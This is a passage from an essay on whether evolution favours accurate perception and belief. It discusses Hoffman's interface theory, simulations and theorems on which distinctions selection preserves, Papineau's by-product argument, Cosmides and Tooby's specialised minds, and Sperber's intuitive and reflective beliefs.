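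The strategy that does better in Prakash and colleagues' comparison depends on correct probabilities about the world, so its success is a poor reason to think that animals do without them. This holds even though Prakash and colleagues think perception does not infer the state of the objective world at all, and would reply that they described both strategies in terms of such probabilities only to compare the two on equal terms.

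The theorem generalises the example. For an animal with *n* possible sensations, Prakash and colleagues calculate that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth with probability at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1). In a very large population, this dominance drives Truth to extinction. The probability is over all possible payoff functions (rules that assign a payoff to each state of the world) and all possible prior probabilities. The bound is one third with 4 sensations, 80% with 11, and 98% with 101.

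Fitness-only always picks the option with the highest average payoff, so Truth cannot pick one with a higher average. The figure for how often Fitness-only does strictly better is less certain. Prakash and colleagues get it by counting the ways the two strategies could have the same favourite, treating all pairings of favourites as equally likely. Since both strategies use the same payoffs and probabilities, they should agree more often than this assumption implies. For example, if each sensation had only one possible cause, they would always agree, however many sensations there were.

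The most important assumption is that the animal has a single payoff function. Such an animal could discard the probabilities and remember only that A is worth 5 and B is worth 6.6. Those two values would be a real interface, containing nothing about foods. But if the animal falls ill and food 1 no longer does it any good, A is worth about 3.5 on average and B only 2.6. An animal that remembered only the two original values will keep choosing B, while one that kept the probabilities can work out the new averages and switch to A.

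Prakash and colleagues answer the objection that payoffs change by saying that both strategies face the same payoff function at any moment, so the theorem still holds. This is true of their Fitness-only strategy, which always has the probabilities it needs to calculate new averages, but not of the animal with two remembered numbers. That animal fits the interface theory much better.

### More goals for the same eyes

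Berke and colleagues give their frog a second goal, finding fly larvae to eat, and the most nutritious larvae live in fresh water. If the colours the frog sees track only how good a pool is for its eggs, it can't distinguish fresh pools from very salty ones, so it will often look for food in the wrong place. If the colours pick out only the freshest pools, it can find food but will be bad at choosing where to lay eggs. Colours that track salinity itself are useful for both goals.

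The frog could still manage with an interface if pools looked one way to it when it was hungry and another way when it was ready to lay. Berke and colleagues think that human vision doesn't change with goals in this way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them. Psychologists call perception "cognitively impenetrable" if a person's goals and knowledge cannot change how things look. Whether human perception is impenetrable remains controversial, and Berke and colleagues make their argument conditional on its being so. Their argument still allows actions to change with goals. A frog can see the same colour on two occasions and respond differently because it wants something else.

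To test the argument, Berke and colleagues adapted simulations from Hoffman's group. The simulated world contained a resource in 11 quantities, and each of 1,000 agents saw every quantity as either red or green. A payoff function assigned a value to each quantity, usually with a peak somewhere along the scale. The team excluded functions that only rose or only fell. In each round, an agent saw between 2 and 11 quantities. It knew the current payoff function, worked out which colour had the higher expected payoff, and took one of that colour. After 100 rounds, agents reproduced in proportion to their total payoff. Offspring inherited their parent's 11 colour assignments, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of switching. The team tried nine different numbers of payoff functions, with 1,000 runs of 1,500 generations for each.

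A perceptual system counted as accurate if its colours split the scale at a single point, so that every red quantity was smaller than every green one or the other way round. With one payoff function, the most common system in the final population was accurate in only 8% of runs. These cases were partly luck, since they tended to arise when the payoff was higher at one end of the scale. The figure rose to 12% with five functions, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000.

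A further set of simulations showed that two separate goals can be enough for perception to become accurate, so accuracy need not be limited to animals with hundreds of them. Berke and colleagues gave the agents two payoff functions and varied how much the functions overlapped. When the functions were almost identical, about 90% of runs ended with an interface. When they overlapped by about half, 91% of runs ended with accurate perception, and when they overlapped by only about a tenth, all runs did. The main simulations needed many more functions because Berke and colleagues drew them at random, and many were alike.

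Neither the starting conditions nor the mutations favoured this result. Only about 1% of the 2,048 possible colourings are accurate by the paper's definition, so nearly all the agents began with inaccurate ones, and most mutations led to inaccurate ones too.

The definition of accuracy is easy to meet, however. With 2,000 payoff functions, 82% of all agents in the final generation split the scale as evenly as possible, with five quantities in one colour and six in the other. Such an agent can tell only whether there is a lot of something or a little. The simulations show that varied goals favour perceptions that preserve the real order of quantities, but because the agents have only two colours, the simulations can't show whether varied goals also favour detail.

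The result also depends on other features of the simulated world. Neighbouring quantities had similar payoffs, as they usually do in nature, where slightly saltier water has slightly different effects. Berke and colleagues expect that no colouring would have an advantage if payoffs varied randomly from one quantity to the next. They also expect interfaces to survive in an animal that can perceive more dimensions than it has tasks, because each dimension could then be specialised for one task. They suggest that a dung beetle may have only one use for its ball of dung, so the interface theory may be correct about dung beetles.

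An animal with one goal can still need accurate perception if its surroundings change. In *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception?*, Angelucci, Fano and colleagues (2023) imagine sparrows feeding on worms that evolve to be smaller. A sparrow that perceives only how good a patch used to be will keep choosing patches with the number of worms that was once best, and its descendants may need generations to readjust. A sparrow that perceives the worms more accurately can move to a patch where they are bigger or more numerous. In their model, an interface, which represents only payoffs, wins while the environment stays the same, as it does in Hoffman's model, but partly accurate perception wins once the environment changes. They also endorse an earlier point about animals that regulate themselves, which is that a frog in unsuitable water needs to know whether the water is too fresh or too salty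 in order to know which way to go. If the frog saw only colours representing payoff, it could tell that something was wrong but not which way to move.

Worden (2024), in *Three-Dimensional Spatial Cognition*, argues that fitness beats truth only when an animal has very few actions to choose from. An animal picking between two foods can rely on a shortcut, but one moving its limbs through a cluttered space has a huge number of possible movements, nearly all of which depend on where things are. Worden measures the selection pressure on a choice by multiplying how often the animal makes it by how much harm a mistake does. By this measure, the pressure for an accurate sense of nearby space is very strong, because mistakes about it can be fatal at any waking moment, but there is very little pressure for accuracy about anything an animal seldom acts on.

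### Which distinctions selection preserves

Berke and colleagues had simulations but no proof. Dalla Riva (2026) supplied the mathematics in a March preprint, *Between Interface and Truth*. In this theory, an animal has a fixed encoding, which assigns a percept to each state of the world. If two states have the same percept, the encoding merges them and the animal can't tell them apart. A task gives every state a value, such as how good a pool is for eggs, and the animal has to estimate that value from the percept alone. Tasks can differ in how often they arise and how much they matter. The animal may respond to a percept differently in each task, but it can't change the encoding.

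Dalla Riva measures an animal's loss by the squared error of its estimates. If a percept stands for only one state, the estimate can be exactly right. If it stands for two states with different values, the best estimate lies between the values and is wrong for both. For two states *a* and *b* with probabilities P(*a*) and P(*b*), the cost of merging them is

cost = [P(*a*) × P(*b*) / (P(*a*) + P(*b*))] × D(*a*, *b*)

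where D(*a*, *b*) is the average, over all the animal's tasks, of the squared difference between the values of *a* and *b*. When more than two states share a percept, the cost is a sum over all the pairs, with the total probability of the group in the denominator.

For example, suppose a frog meets fresh, brackish and very salty pools equally often. Fresh and very salty pools are both worth 0 for eggs, so if the frog only lays eggs, D is 0 and the loss from merging them is 0. Now suppose half of its choices are about larvae, for which fresh pools are worth 1 and very salty pools 0. D becomes 1/2, and the loss from merging is 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12. If only one choice in a hundred were about larvae, the loss would fall to 1/600.

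Two states are "separated" if some task the animal faces gives them different values (D > 0). Dalla Riva proves that an encoding has no loss if and only if it never merges separated states. A new task can separate states that the old tasks treated alike, but it can't undo a separation, so the number of distinctions an animal needs grows or stays the same as its tasks become more diverse. It stays the same if the new task depends only on distinctions that the old tasks already required.

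Many animals have too few percepts to distinguish every state that matters to their tasks. The best encoding then merges the states whose merging reduces success least, which tend to be states that are rare or that differ only in minor tasks. In Dalla Riva's example, a bird of prey does best with eyes that are good at detecting movement and poor at distinguishing the textures of still objects.

Evolution cannot always reach the best encoding. Dalla Riva proves that, in a model with a very large population, selection and mutation lead to the best encodings accessible through viable mutations, provided that one group of accessible encodings has the advantage. In simulations with 11 states, 11 percepts and populations of 500, weak selection was a further limit. When the tasks strongly separated even the two most similar states (D about 1.0), about 63% of the population ended up with encodings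 that kept all 11 states apart. That share was about 17% when D for the most similar pair was about 0.22, and almost zero when D was much smaller, because selection was too weak to repair the damage done by mutation.

The number of tasks in each generation made almost no difference to these figures, which agrees with what Berke and colleagues found when they gave agents only two goals. The figures depend instead on how differently the tasks treat similar states. If a distinction doesn't affect success at any of the tasks, selection on a hundred of them is no more likely to preserve it than selection on one.

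Dalla Riva's simulated populations also had similar average losses, whether most of their members had accurate encodings or almost none did. Populations with inaccurate encodings merged states that hardly differed in value, so they lost little. An observer who measured only how well the animals did could not have told which populations saw the world accurately.

The theory also covers the distinctions that selection doesn't preserve. If no task separates two states, an encoding that merges them does as well as one that keeps them apart. Selection then has no effect on the distinction, and mutation can destroy it without reducing fitness. Dalla Riva takes this to settle the dispute between Hoffman and Berke. On this reading, Hoffman is right that selection doesn't favour accuracy as such and has no effect on distinctions that never matter to fitness, but Berke is also right that a fixed encoding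 with many uses must respect the distinctions that do matter.

Part of Hoffman's argument survives even in this case. An encoding works just as well if the animal's percepts are swapped, as long as it still distinguishes the same states. Plantinga's hominid, who thinks that everything around him is a witch, has an encoding that meets this standard, because he can still tell those things apart. So Dalla Riva's theorem supports accuracy about the differences between things, but doesn't show whether the animal is right about what they are.

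A critic might call the argument circular, since it derives accurate perception from the assumption that differences in the world matter. Dalla Riva answers that an animal's surroundings determine which differences matter, and that the theorem derives what follows from those differences without specifying them, much as Newton's laws don't specify where the planets are. This is a good answer, but it means that anyone who uses the theorem to defend a particular human belief must first show that our ancestors' success depended on the distinction the belief draws.

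### A world with four states

Suppose the world has four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and an animal's first task is to name the left-hand digit. The animal needs only one bit of information, enough to cut the possibilities from four to two. It can score perfectly with an encoding that groups 00 with 01 and 10 with 11.

Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Less Information Pay?*, worked out the best possible score for all 15 ways of grouping the four states. Four of the groupings show what happens when the animal gets a second task, to name the right-hand digit:

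| States that share a percept | Information kept | First digit | Second digit | Do the digits differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 with 01; 10 with 11 | 1 bit | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 00 with 01 | 1.5 bits | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| 00 with 10 | 1.5 bits | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| None | 2 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The one-bit encoding that was perfect for the first digit is no better than guessing on the second. Only the encoding that keeps all four states apart is perfect at both. Dalla Riva's formula gives the same result. If the two tasks are equally common and each digit is worth its own value, 00 and 01 differ in one task out of two, so D is 1/2. Each state has a probability of 1/4, so the loss from merging 00 and 01 is 1/8 × 1/2, or 1/16. The loss was zero when the first digit was the only task.

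The table also shows that more information isn't always more useful. The encoding that merges only 00 with 10 keeps 1.5 bits, but it does worse at naming the first digit than the encoding that keeps one bit, because 00 and 10 differ in their first digit. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues checked every case in which one encoding preserves all the distinctions of another and adds more, which gave 135 comparisons over the three tasks. The extra distinctions raised the best possible score in 90 of them, left it unchanged in 45 and never lowered it. Removing a distinction can therefore be an advantage only if keeping it uses up some resource. If each bit used even a little of that resource, an animal that only ever named the first digit would do better with one bit than with two.

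The last column of the table shows a task that the animal never had to perform. An encoding that keeps all four states apart because both digits matter also contains everything needed to judge whether the digits differ, so the animal has this information without any selection for that task. It would still have to learn a new response. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues found that a rule for acting that is perfect in one of the three tasks is never the best rule for another, even when the encoding is complete.

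Now suppose that each state also comes in red or blue, making eight states in all. Neither digit depends on the colour, so red 00 and blue 00 have the same value in every task, and an animal that merges them does no worse. An animal with only four percepts must ignore the colour to name both digits perfectly. An animal with eight could keep the colour, but selection would not stop it from being lost. However many tasks about the digits we added, an animal could do them all perfectly without being able to tell red from blue.

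### From distinctions to degrees of belief

A similar result holds for credences. Suppose a bet pays 1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. Someone with credence *x* in rain will buy the bet whenever its price is below *x*. If the price is always the same, say 0.2, she needs very little accuracy, because she will buy at any credence above 0.2. Credences of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.99 all do equally well, as did the two animals that fled from every rustle.

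If the price varies, the buyer's credence *x* matters more. Suppose the price is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and compare her with someone who knows whether it will rain. If it rains, every bet was worth buying, and she has missed those priced above *x*. A missed bet at price *c* would have gained her 1 − *c*, and adding up these gains over prices from *x* to 1 gives an average loss of (1 − *x*)²/2. If it stays dry, she has lost the price of every bet below *x*, and adding up those prices from 0 to *x* gives an average loss of *x*²/2.

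Suppose that it rains on a proportion *p* of such days. Her average loss is then

*p* × (1 − *x*)²/2 + (1 − *p*) × *x*²/2

which is smallest when *x* equals *p*. Any other credence adds exactly (*x* − *p*)²/2 to the loss. If it rains on 30% of days, a credence of 0.3 loses 0.105 per bet on average and a credence of 0.6 loses 0.15. These losses therefore form a proper scoring rule, a way of scoring stated probabilities under which people get the best expected score by reporting their real credences. Nobody had to decide that accuracy was valuable in itself, since the rule follows from money lost on bets at many different prices.

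Knowing more than calibration requires also reduces the same losses. The forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated and loses 0.105 per bet. Suppose the chance of rain was 50% on the cloudier half of the days and 10% on the other half. If she had looked at the sky and used those probabilities, her average loss would have been 0.085.

Prices can be spread unevenly. The statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that different spreads of prices produce different proper scoring rules, and in 2017 the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein used this connection to explain the practical value of accurate credences. If all the prices lie between 0.2 and 0.5, a credence of 0.6 is as good as one of 0.9, because no price falls between them. The equivalent of Dalla Riva's separation condition here is that selection can favour one credence over another only if the animal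 sometimes faces a decision where the two credences would lead to different choices.

### Questions that no task asks

All these results concern propositions that affect success at some task, at least indirectly. If nobody ever has to act on a proposition, every credence in it from 0 to 1 does equally well. Adding more tasks doesn't help if none of them depends on the proposition, as the red and blue states show. For most of human history, the distance to the stars probably had no bearing on any task.

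But the models also make useless distinctions very easy to lose. In the simulations by Berke and colleagues, each of the 11 colours could mutate without affecting the other ten, and Dalla Riva's main example of mutation works the same way. An animal built like that could stop seeing one difference and still see all the others. If people instead use the same habits of reasoning for useful and useless questions, as step 2 of the by-product argument claims, a mutation that made them reason carelessly about the stars might make them careless about lions too.

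## Why would accuracy spread to beliefs that make no difference to action?

Steps 2 and 3 of the by-product argument imply that people who reason carefully about lions will usually reason carefully about the stars too. Papineau gives a detailed account of how people came to be accurate on so many subjects. He thinks that people are naturally rather poor reasoners who become accurate by noticing this and correcting it.

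### Improving on natural methods

Papineau begins with puzzles that most people get wrong. In one, 1% of people like you have a cancer. A test detects every case, but also gives a positive result for 10% of people who don't have the cancer. You test positive. Among 1,000 people like you, all 10 who have the cancer will test positive, as will 99 of the 990 who don't. The probability that you have it is therefore 10/109, or about 9%. Psychologists of different schools agree that people get such puzzles wrong because they rely on quick methods of judgement, which worked well enough for our ancestors. This raises the familiar question of how people who reason so badly managed to send a man to the moon.

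Papineau answers that people can recognise the kinds of problem on which their intuition misleads them, work out which methods give true answers, and practise those methods. Someone who has studied probability, for example, calculates the answer instead of guessing. Papineau sees the same strategy in the written records of ancient astronomers, the procedures of law courts and double-entry bookkeeping. Only a few people have to understand why a method works, because schools can teach it to everyone else.

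This strategy depends on two abilities that our ancestors needed for other reasons. One is understanding other people's minds. Psychologists test it by telling a child that Sally puts her sweets in a basket, and that her mother moves them to a drawer while Sally is out. Between the ages of three and four, children begin to predict that Sally will look in the basket. A child who can do this understands that beliefs can be false, and can want to avoid Sally's mistake without having an abstract idea of truth. A hunter who wants to know whether the tiger is in the tree wants to believe that it is there if it is, and that it isn't if it isn't. That is enough to start him looking for a better way to find out.

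The other ability is means-end reasoning, which Papineau defines as combining separate pieces of general information to choose an action. He imagines an animal that shakes trees to get fruit and throws things at bears to drive them away. If it meets a bear when it has nothing to throw, it can't work out, as a human could, that it should shake a tree and throw the fruit. Humans can use the same kind of reasoning to work out that doing the sum would help them avoid error. Papineau thinks means-end reasoning must have involved some selection of its own, since it is useless unless it can change behaviour. But once people had both abilities, they could pursue truth on any subject without further evolution, so their wide-ranging accuracy is a by-product.

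The quick methods don't go away. The wrong answer to the cancer puzzle can still feel right to someone who has done the sum, much as the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after they have been measured. On Papineau's account, quick judgement controls what people do in a hurry, and deliberate reasoning takes over when the stakes are high and there is time to think. This is a problem for the by-product argument, because people have time to think about idle questions but nothing at stake in them.

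### A taste for truth

A person who wants true beliefs only as a means to food and safety has no reason to want them about the stars. Papineau suggests that selection later gave people a desire for truth itself, much like the desires for food, warmth and sex. Our ancestors couldn't have worked out what would lead to reproductive success, so those who wanted these things for their own sake did better. They may also have failed to see that true beliefs would help them get what they wanted, in which case those who enjoyed finding things out would have had an advantage. Genes need not have produced this desire alone, because once a group had begun to value truth, selection would have favoured any gene that made children quicker to learn to value it.

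If Papineau is right, this desire extends accuracy directly to idle questions, because it doesn't depend on whether the answer is useful. His main evidence is that people investigate matters such as the origin of the universe, although he concedes that culture could explain this. He also notes that people apply the concept of knowledge even to the man who counted his blades of grass, which suggests to Papineau that they have an inborn capacity to recognise reliable sources on any subject.

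Some of Papineau's colleagues objected that finding things out takes time and effort, so selection should have favoured a desire for truth that varied with how much effort a question took and how much it mattered. He replies that evolution often produces less than the best design, and that means-end reasoning needed accurate information so badly that an indiscriminate desire for truth was good enough. That is possible, but he doesn't show that a more selective desire could not have evolved. People's curiosity does seem to be selective, since most are keener to know what their neighbours are doing than how many blades of grass are in their neighbours' gardens.

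### What the stars are

At least four other mechanisms could make people accurate about matters that don't affect their actions: shared machinery, unknown future use, inference and taught standards. We can compare them by asking how each would affect the same false belief.

*African Ethnoastronomy*, a page from the Astronomical Society of Southern Africa, reports several accounts of the stars among the !Kung, who traditionally lived by hunting and gathering. In one, the stars are creatures like tiny porcupines, with legs, ears, teeth and spines. In another, they are ant lions, insects whose larvae dig pits in sand to trap ants. They watch from overhead with bright eyes and drop to the ground when they see an ant. Some people said all the stars fall to the ground each morning, where we see them as insects. The archive Digital Bleek and Lloyd lists a similar belief, recorded in 1881, that stars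 are small dark things that live in the ground and run off into the sky at night.

A forager might hear one of these stories about the stars as a child and believe it all her life. She may need to know where certain stars rise, to find her way or tell the season, but she doesn't need to know what they are. So she can be wrong about what they are and still be right about everything that matters to her, like Plantinga's hominid who takes every tiger for a witch.

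### Shared machinery

A general rule can be simpler than a rule with exceptions. *Darwinian Epistemology* (Brigham, 2014), a thesis on whether evolution could have made people reliable about matters irrelevant to survival, summarises an argument of this kind by Elliott Sober. Suppose every emerald anyone has seen is green. This fits both the rule that all emeralds are green and the rule that emeralds are green until some future date and blue afterwards. Both rules work equally well until that date. Sober argues that selection would favour minds that prefer the simpler rule, and that this practical habit could later serve science. The philosopher Joshua Schechter has made a related argument about deductive reasoning.

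In the same way, "ask for evidence" is simpler than "ask for evidence unless the answer makes no difference". To follow the second rule, a person has to decide which questions make no difference. Suppose that a forager considers 1,000 questions, that 100 of them make no difference, and that careful thought takes 1 unit of effort per question. Skipping those 100 saves her 100 units. But if sorting takes 0.05 units per question, she uses 50 units to sort them all. If she also dismisses 1% of the 900 useful questions by mistake, at a net loss of 10 units each, she loses another 90. The second rule leaves her 40 units worse off, so she should think carefully about every question.

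But if half the questions were idle, the exception would save 500 units, and sorting and mistakes would use up only 100. So a general rule is better only when idle questions are few or hard to recognise. Questions about what the stars are seem fairly easy to recognise as idle.

Shared habits can also spread error. At night, two bright points beyond the fire may well be an animal's eyes, and a forager is safer if she thinks of animals when she sees such points. If she applies the same habit to the sky, she may conclude that the stars are animals with bright eyes. Peirce's principle about copper is likewise much less safe when applied to brass. Shared machinery might therefore have helped produce the belief about ant lions. It would correct that belief only if she came across the kind of evidence that normally changes her mind, such as a close look at a star.

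### Unknown future use

An accurate belief that is useless today may become useful later, as the herder's knowledge of a distant spring did when the drought came. The philosopher Kim Sterelny, whose view Brigham also summarises, uses the term "decoupled representations" for mental states that track some feature of the world but don't have the function of controlling any particular behaviour. An animal that merely walks towards the smell of water can use the smell for nothing else, whereas a person who knows where the spring is can use that knowledge to find water, to ambush game that drinks there, or to avoid lions that hunt there.

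The possibility that a belief will matter later is a reason to get it right only where the chance of future use is worth the effort. If a belief has a 5% chance of ever mattering, and an error would then lose 100 units, getting it right is worth up to 5 units of effort. The chance that the nature of the stars would ever affect a forager's decisions was practically zero.

Selection could still have favoured accuracy about a whole class of things, most of them useless, if people couldn't tell which ones would matter. Papineau uses this idea to explain research into the origin of the universe. But people often can tell, as when a forager knows that the age of a footprint is more likely to matter than the nature of a star. The better people are at judging what will be useful, the less this mechanism improves accuracy about everything else, so it probably wouldn't make the belief about the stars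 more accurate.

### Inference

Cosmides and Tooby, in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, describe how errors spread through a mind that combines its beliefs. A false belief can combine with true ones to produce more false beliefs, just as one wrong entry in a running total makes every later total wrong. Eventually one of these false beliefs concerns something that matters, and the person acts on it, fails, and has a reason to look for the mistake.

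For accuracy to spread to a belief that makes no difference to action, the belief has to be free to combine with others, the resulting conclusions have to bear on some practical matter, and the person has to trace any practical failure back to the belief. The story about ant lions does have a consequence that someone could check. If every ant lion is a star that comes down at dawn and returns to the sky at night, there should be none in their pits after dark. A forager who found one there at midnight would have evidence against the story, but she loses nothing by never looking. If she does look, she can still decide that only some ant lions are stars. The story about porcupines is even harder to disprove, because it doesn't say where to look for them.

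How long a false belief lasts depends on how close it is to practical matters. If false beliefs each had a 10% chance per year of causing a failure that exposed them, only about 1.5% would survive 40 years. If the chance were 1%, about 67% would survive, and if it were one in 10,000, more than 99% would. Inference could therefore remove many false beliefs about animals and plants within a lifetime, while leaving nearly all false beliefs about the nature of the stars.

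### Taught standards

Brigham borrows a distinction from Robert McCauley between skills that nearly everyone develops without special teaching, such as walking and talking, and skills that become automatic only with practice, such as playing the piano or using advanced logic. He illustrates it with a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, B, 2 and 3, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel has an even number on the back? The answer is A and 3, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people get this wrong, but they can learn the logic and then apply it to any subject.

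People can also teach each other to use instruments. In Brigham's example, the human scalp is especially sensitive to cold, which helps protect the brain but makes the scalp a poor guide to how cold the air is. A thermometer doesn't have this bias, and anyone can check the reading.

Brigham concludes that evolution could have made people reliable about matters irrelevant to survival. He argues that it is logically possible that evolution produced abilities that training can extend in this way, and that we should consider this plausible unless someone finds a good reason to reject it. This is a weak argument, because many false ideas are logically possible. People do learn logic and use thermometers, which is much better evidence for his conclusion.

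Taught standards are the most likely to make the forager give up her belief. If she had learned to ask of every claim how anyone could know it, she would find that her parents had the story from their parents, and that nobody in the chain had any way of finding out whether it was true. She might then drop the belief, but she wouldn't discover the truth, since nobody could show what stars are made of until astronomers learned to analyse starlight in the nineteenth century. A standard of consistency alone would be less likely to change her mind, because a story about tiny porcupines in the sky need not contradict anything else she believes.

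The weakness of this mechanism is that a community can limit its standards to certain subjects. It may encourage children to question a tracker's reading of a footprint but not their elders' stories. Two people with the same inherited abilities could then differ greatly in how accurate they are about matters that don't affect what they do. For example, only one of them might ask for evidence about the stars because of their different upbringings, even though selection had given both the ability to learn to ask for it.

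### The case for specialised minds

All this assumes that people have a general ability to reason that they can apply to new subjects. Cosmides and Tooby think that most human intelligence comes from a large number of specialised systems, each adapted to a problem that our ancestors faced repeatedly. Their argument in *Reasoning and Natural Selection* starts from the fact that different problems often have different best solutions. Vervet monkeys, for example, have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They respond to a leopard by climbing a tree, but to an eagle by looking up or diving into the bushes. A single call for every predator would be simpler, but the monkeys wouldn't know how to respond to it.

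They also argue that a completely general learner could learn nothing. It would have to take seriously infinitely many possible connections, such as that the sun will rise tomorrow if one's elbow itches. To learn anything, a mind must start with assumptions about which connections are likely, and the best assumptions for predicting falling rocks are useless for predicting people.

If minds work this way, accuracy may be confined to the conditions in which each system evolved. Cosmides and Tooby give the example of colour vision. A banana looks yellow at noon and at sunset, although it reflects much more red light at sunset, because the visual system corrects for natural changes in daylight. But it can't correct for the sodium lamps in some car parks, which make red, green and blue cars all look a muddy brown. The system still operates under these lamps, as step 3 implies, but it gets the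 colours wrong.

Cosmides and Tooby's most direct evidence against general reasoning comes from Wason's card puzzle. When the rule concerns something unfamiliar, fewer than 25% of people choose the right cards. When the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 20, about 75% correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic is the same. Cosmides and Tooby attribute the difference to a specialised ability to detect cheats, people who take a benefit without paying for it. They tested this by reversing the rule to, in effect, "If you pay, you get the benefit". Logic now requires checking those who have paid and those who have not received the benefit. About three-quarters of people still looked for cheats, checking those who had taken the benefit and those who hadn't paid, even though this was logically the wrong answer.

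The experiment is good evidence that untrained people don't apply one logical rule to every subject, but it doesn't show that they can't learn to. Cosmides and Tooby also report that people reason much better about probabilities when the problem makes clear that the cases were chosen at random, so some failures may come from how experimenters describe the problem.

Cosmides and Tooby agree that people can improvise solutions to new problems. Some !Kung hunters poison their arrows with the larvae of a local beetle, and no inherited system could be specifically for beetles and arrows. They tentatively suggest that people combine the results of many specialised systems, perhaps with some general methods of reasoning. This is close to what Papineau says about shaking a tree to get fruit to throw at a bear, and it is enough to save a modest version of step 2.

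This account is less help in explaining accurate beliefs about the stars. On this account, people understand a new situation as a new combination of familiar kinds of thing, and Cosmides and Tooby expect improvisation to stall when something really new turns up. A forager can think of a star as an animal, a fire or a stone, but nothing in her experience resembles a vast ball of hot gas trillions of miles away.

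### Keeping beliefs apart

Cosmides and Tooby also describe a way for people to live with false beliefs without removing them. Much useful information is true only within limits. The belief that the mushrooms are edible may be true here and fatally wrong three miles away. If Bo believes his arrows are at the camp but someone has stolen them, knowing his belief helps others predict where he will look, but not find the arrows. Cosmides and Tooby suggest that the mind attaches labels such as "here" or "Bo believes" to such information, and that these labels limit the conclusions people draw from it. They call this system "scope syntax".

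A forager might therefore store the story about the stars as "the old people say that stars are ant lions". She will use this belief to predict what the old people will say around the fire, but not whether she will find an ant lion in its pit at midnight. The story can't combine with her other beliefs to produce a false prediction, so the inference mechanism is blocked. If selection reduced the harm from errors by keeping them apart like this, there was less selection pressure to get rid of them.

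Someone who treats the story only as something the old people say isn't mistaken, since they do say it. But she might be sure the story is true, and tell it to her children as the truth, without ever drawing a conclusion from it about real insects. Cosmides and Tooby note that groups often need shared ideas to act together, and that people can keep consulting these ideas indefinitely without letting them affect the rest of what they know. Many labels keep a claim separate only until the person has decided whether it is true, but nothing forces her to decide about an idle one.

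### When care takes time

In the models of perception, selection had no effect on distinctions that never mattered, although mutation could destroy them. Accuracy in reasoning may fare worse, because careful thinking takes time that a person could spend looking for food. Cosmides and Tooby point out that selection can favour the search for truth only to the extent that it helps an organism reproduce. Selection would therefore favour people who thought carefully only about useful questions.

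The main disagreement about step 3 is whether people can separate the two, and the evidence suggests that they can to some extent. The card puzzle results show that the subject affects how people reason, and on Papineau's own account, deliberate reasoning starts when the stakes are high. But people who put less effort into idle questions don't necessarily get most of them wrong. They fall back on quick methods, which are often right about subjects that resemble everyday ones, such as where a distant river is likely to flow. The risk of error is greatest with subjects like the nature of the stars, where the quick answer is wrong and only a long investigation would correct it.

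### Avoiding false beliefs and removing old ones

A person can keep her beliefs accurate by being careful about what she accepts, or by reviewing what she already believes and discarding what is false. The by-product argument depends on both habits, one for each of the two claims in step 4.

Going back over old beliefs is much harder. Someone with 10,000 beliefs would have to compare almost 50 million pairs to check each pair for contradictions. At one pair per second, without stopping, this would take about 19 months, and she would still miss any contradiction that involved three beliefs at once. In practice, people notice a contradiction when both beliefs happen to come to mind together.

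People could search for their mistaken beliefs more efficiently if they remembered where each belief came from. Cosmides and Tooby give the example of a stock tip from a trader who is later indicted for manipulating the market. Someone who remembers that the tip came from him can reconsider it. But remembering sources takes mental resources, and people tend to forget them once a belief seems well established. Most of us don't remember who first told us that apples are edible. If we later learn that someone misled us, we can't find all the beliefs we got from them. Cosmides and Tooby think our minds are full of errors that survived this way.

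How much this matters depends on how many beliefs people acquire before they can judge them. Suppose someone takes in 1,000 idle beliefs as a child, 40% of them false, and forms another 2,000 as a careful adult, 10% of them false. Even if she never discards any, only 600 of the 3,000, or 20%, are false. She is mostly accurate, although two-thirds of her errors date from childhood. But if she had taken in 2,000 as a child, 80% of them false, and only 1,000 as an adult, still 10% false, then 57% of her beliefs would be false unless she had some way of removing old errors.

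The forager learned about the stars as a child, so being careful about new claims doesn't help her correct a mistake in what she learned. She has to come across a contradiction by accident or be in the habit of questioning things she already feels sure of. Selection for accuracy in practical matters gives little reason to expect that habit. If she is wrong about where to find water, she finds out when she gets there, so she can correct her practical mistakes as they come to light without ever looking for mistakes in her other beliefs.

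## Do people in fact give up false beliefs that cost them nothing?

Step 4 of the by-product argument implies that people will drop a false belief when they come across evidence against it, even if the belief has never done them any harm. Researchers can test this prediction, but it is hard to find out what people believe. Surveys record many false statements about politics, medicine and the supernatural, but someone who makes such a statement may never rely on it, and may not even think it is true.

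### Two ways of believing

Anthropologists face the same difficulty when they write that a certain people "believes" something strange. Sperber (1997) argued in *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs* that they use one word for two states of mind. A person draws conclusions and makes decisions from an intuitive belief without having to think about how she came by it. If she hears the doorbell, she believes that somebody is at the door and gets up. A reflective belief is embedded in another belief that gives her a reason to accept it, such as the belief that a reliable teacher said so.

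Sperber gives the example of a girl called Lisa, whose science teacher says that there are millions of suns in the universe. Lisa has always taken "Sun" to be the name of a single object, so she doesn't fully understand him. But she trusts him, and from then on she will repeat the claim and agree when others make it. In the same way, a boy called Bob learns at Sunday school that the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are one.

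A pupil who trusts her teacher might simply unwrap the claim and add it to everything else she knows. Sperber accepts that people often do this, for example when a railway employee tells them the time of the last train. But he argues that they can't do it with an idea they only half understand, because they can't yet think with it. This is convincing for Lisa and Bob, but it is less clear that people also keep ideas wrapped when they fully understand them. In a blog post, *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing*, Sperber reports that the anthropologist Maurice Bloch remained unconvinced by the whole distinction after many years of argument.

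Reflective beliefs work much like the labelled stories that Cosmides and Tooby described, so practical failure rarely exposes the false ones. But reflective beliefs are not always worse than intuitive ones. Lisa's belief is true, and Sperber treats scientific beliefs as typical reflective beliefs. A student may accept a theorem because her teacher vouches for it, and later because she has followed the proof. The accuracy of reflective beliefs therefore depends mainly on whom people trust and which arguments they accept.

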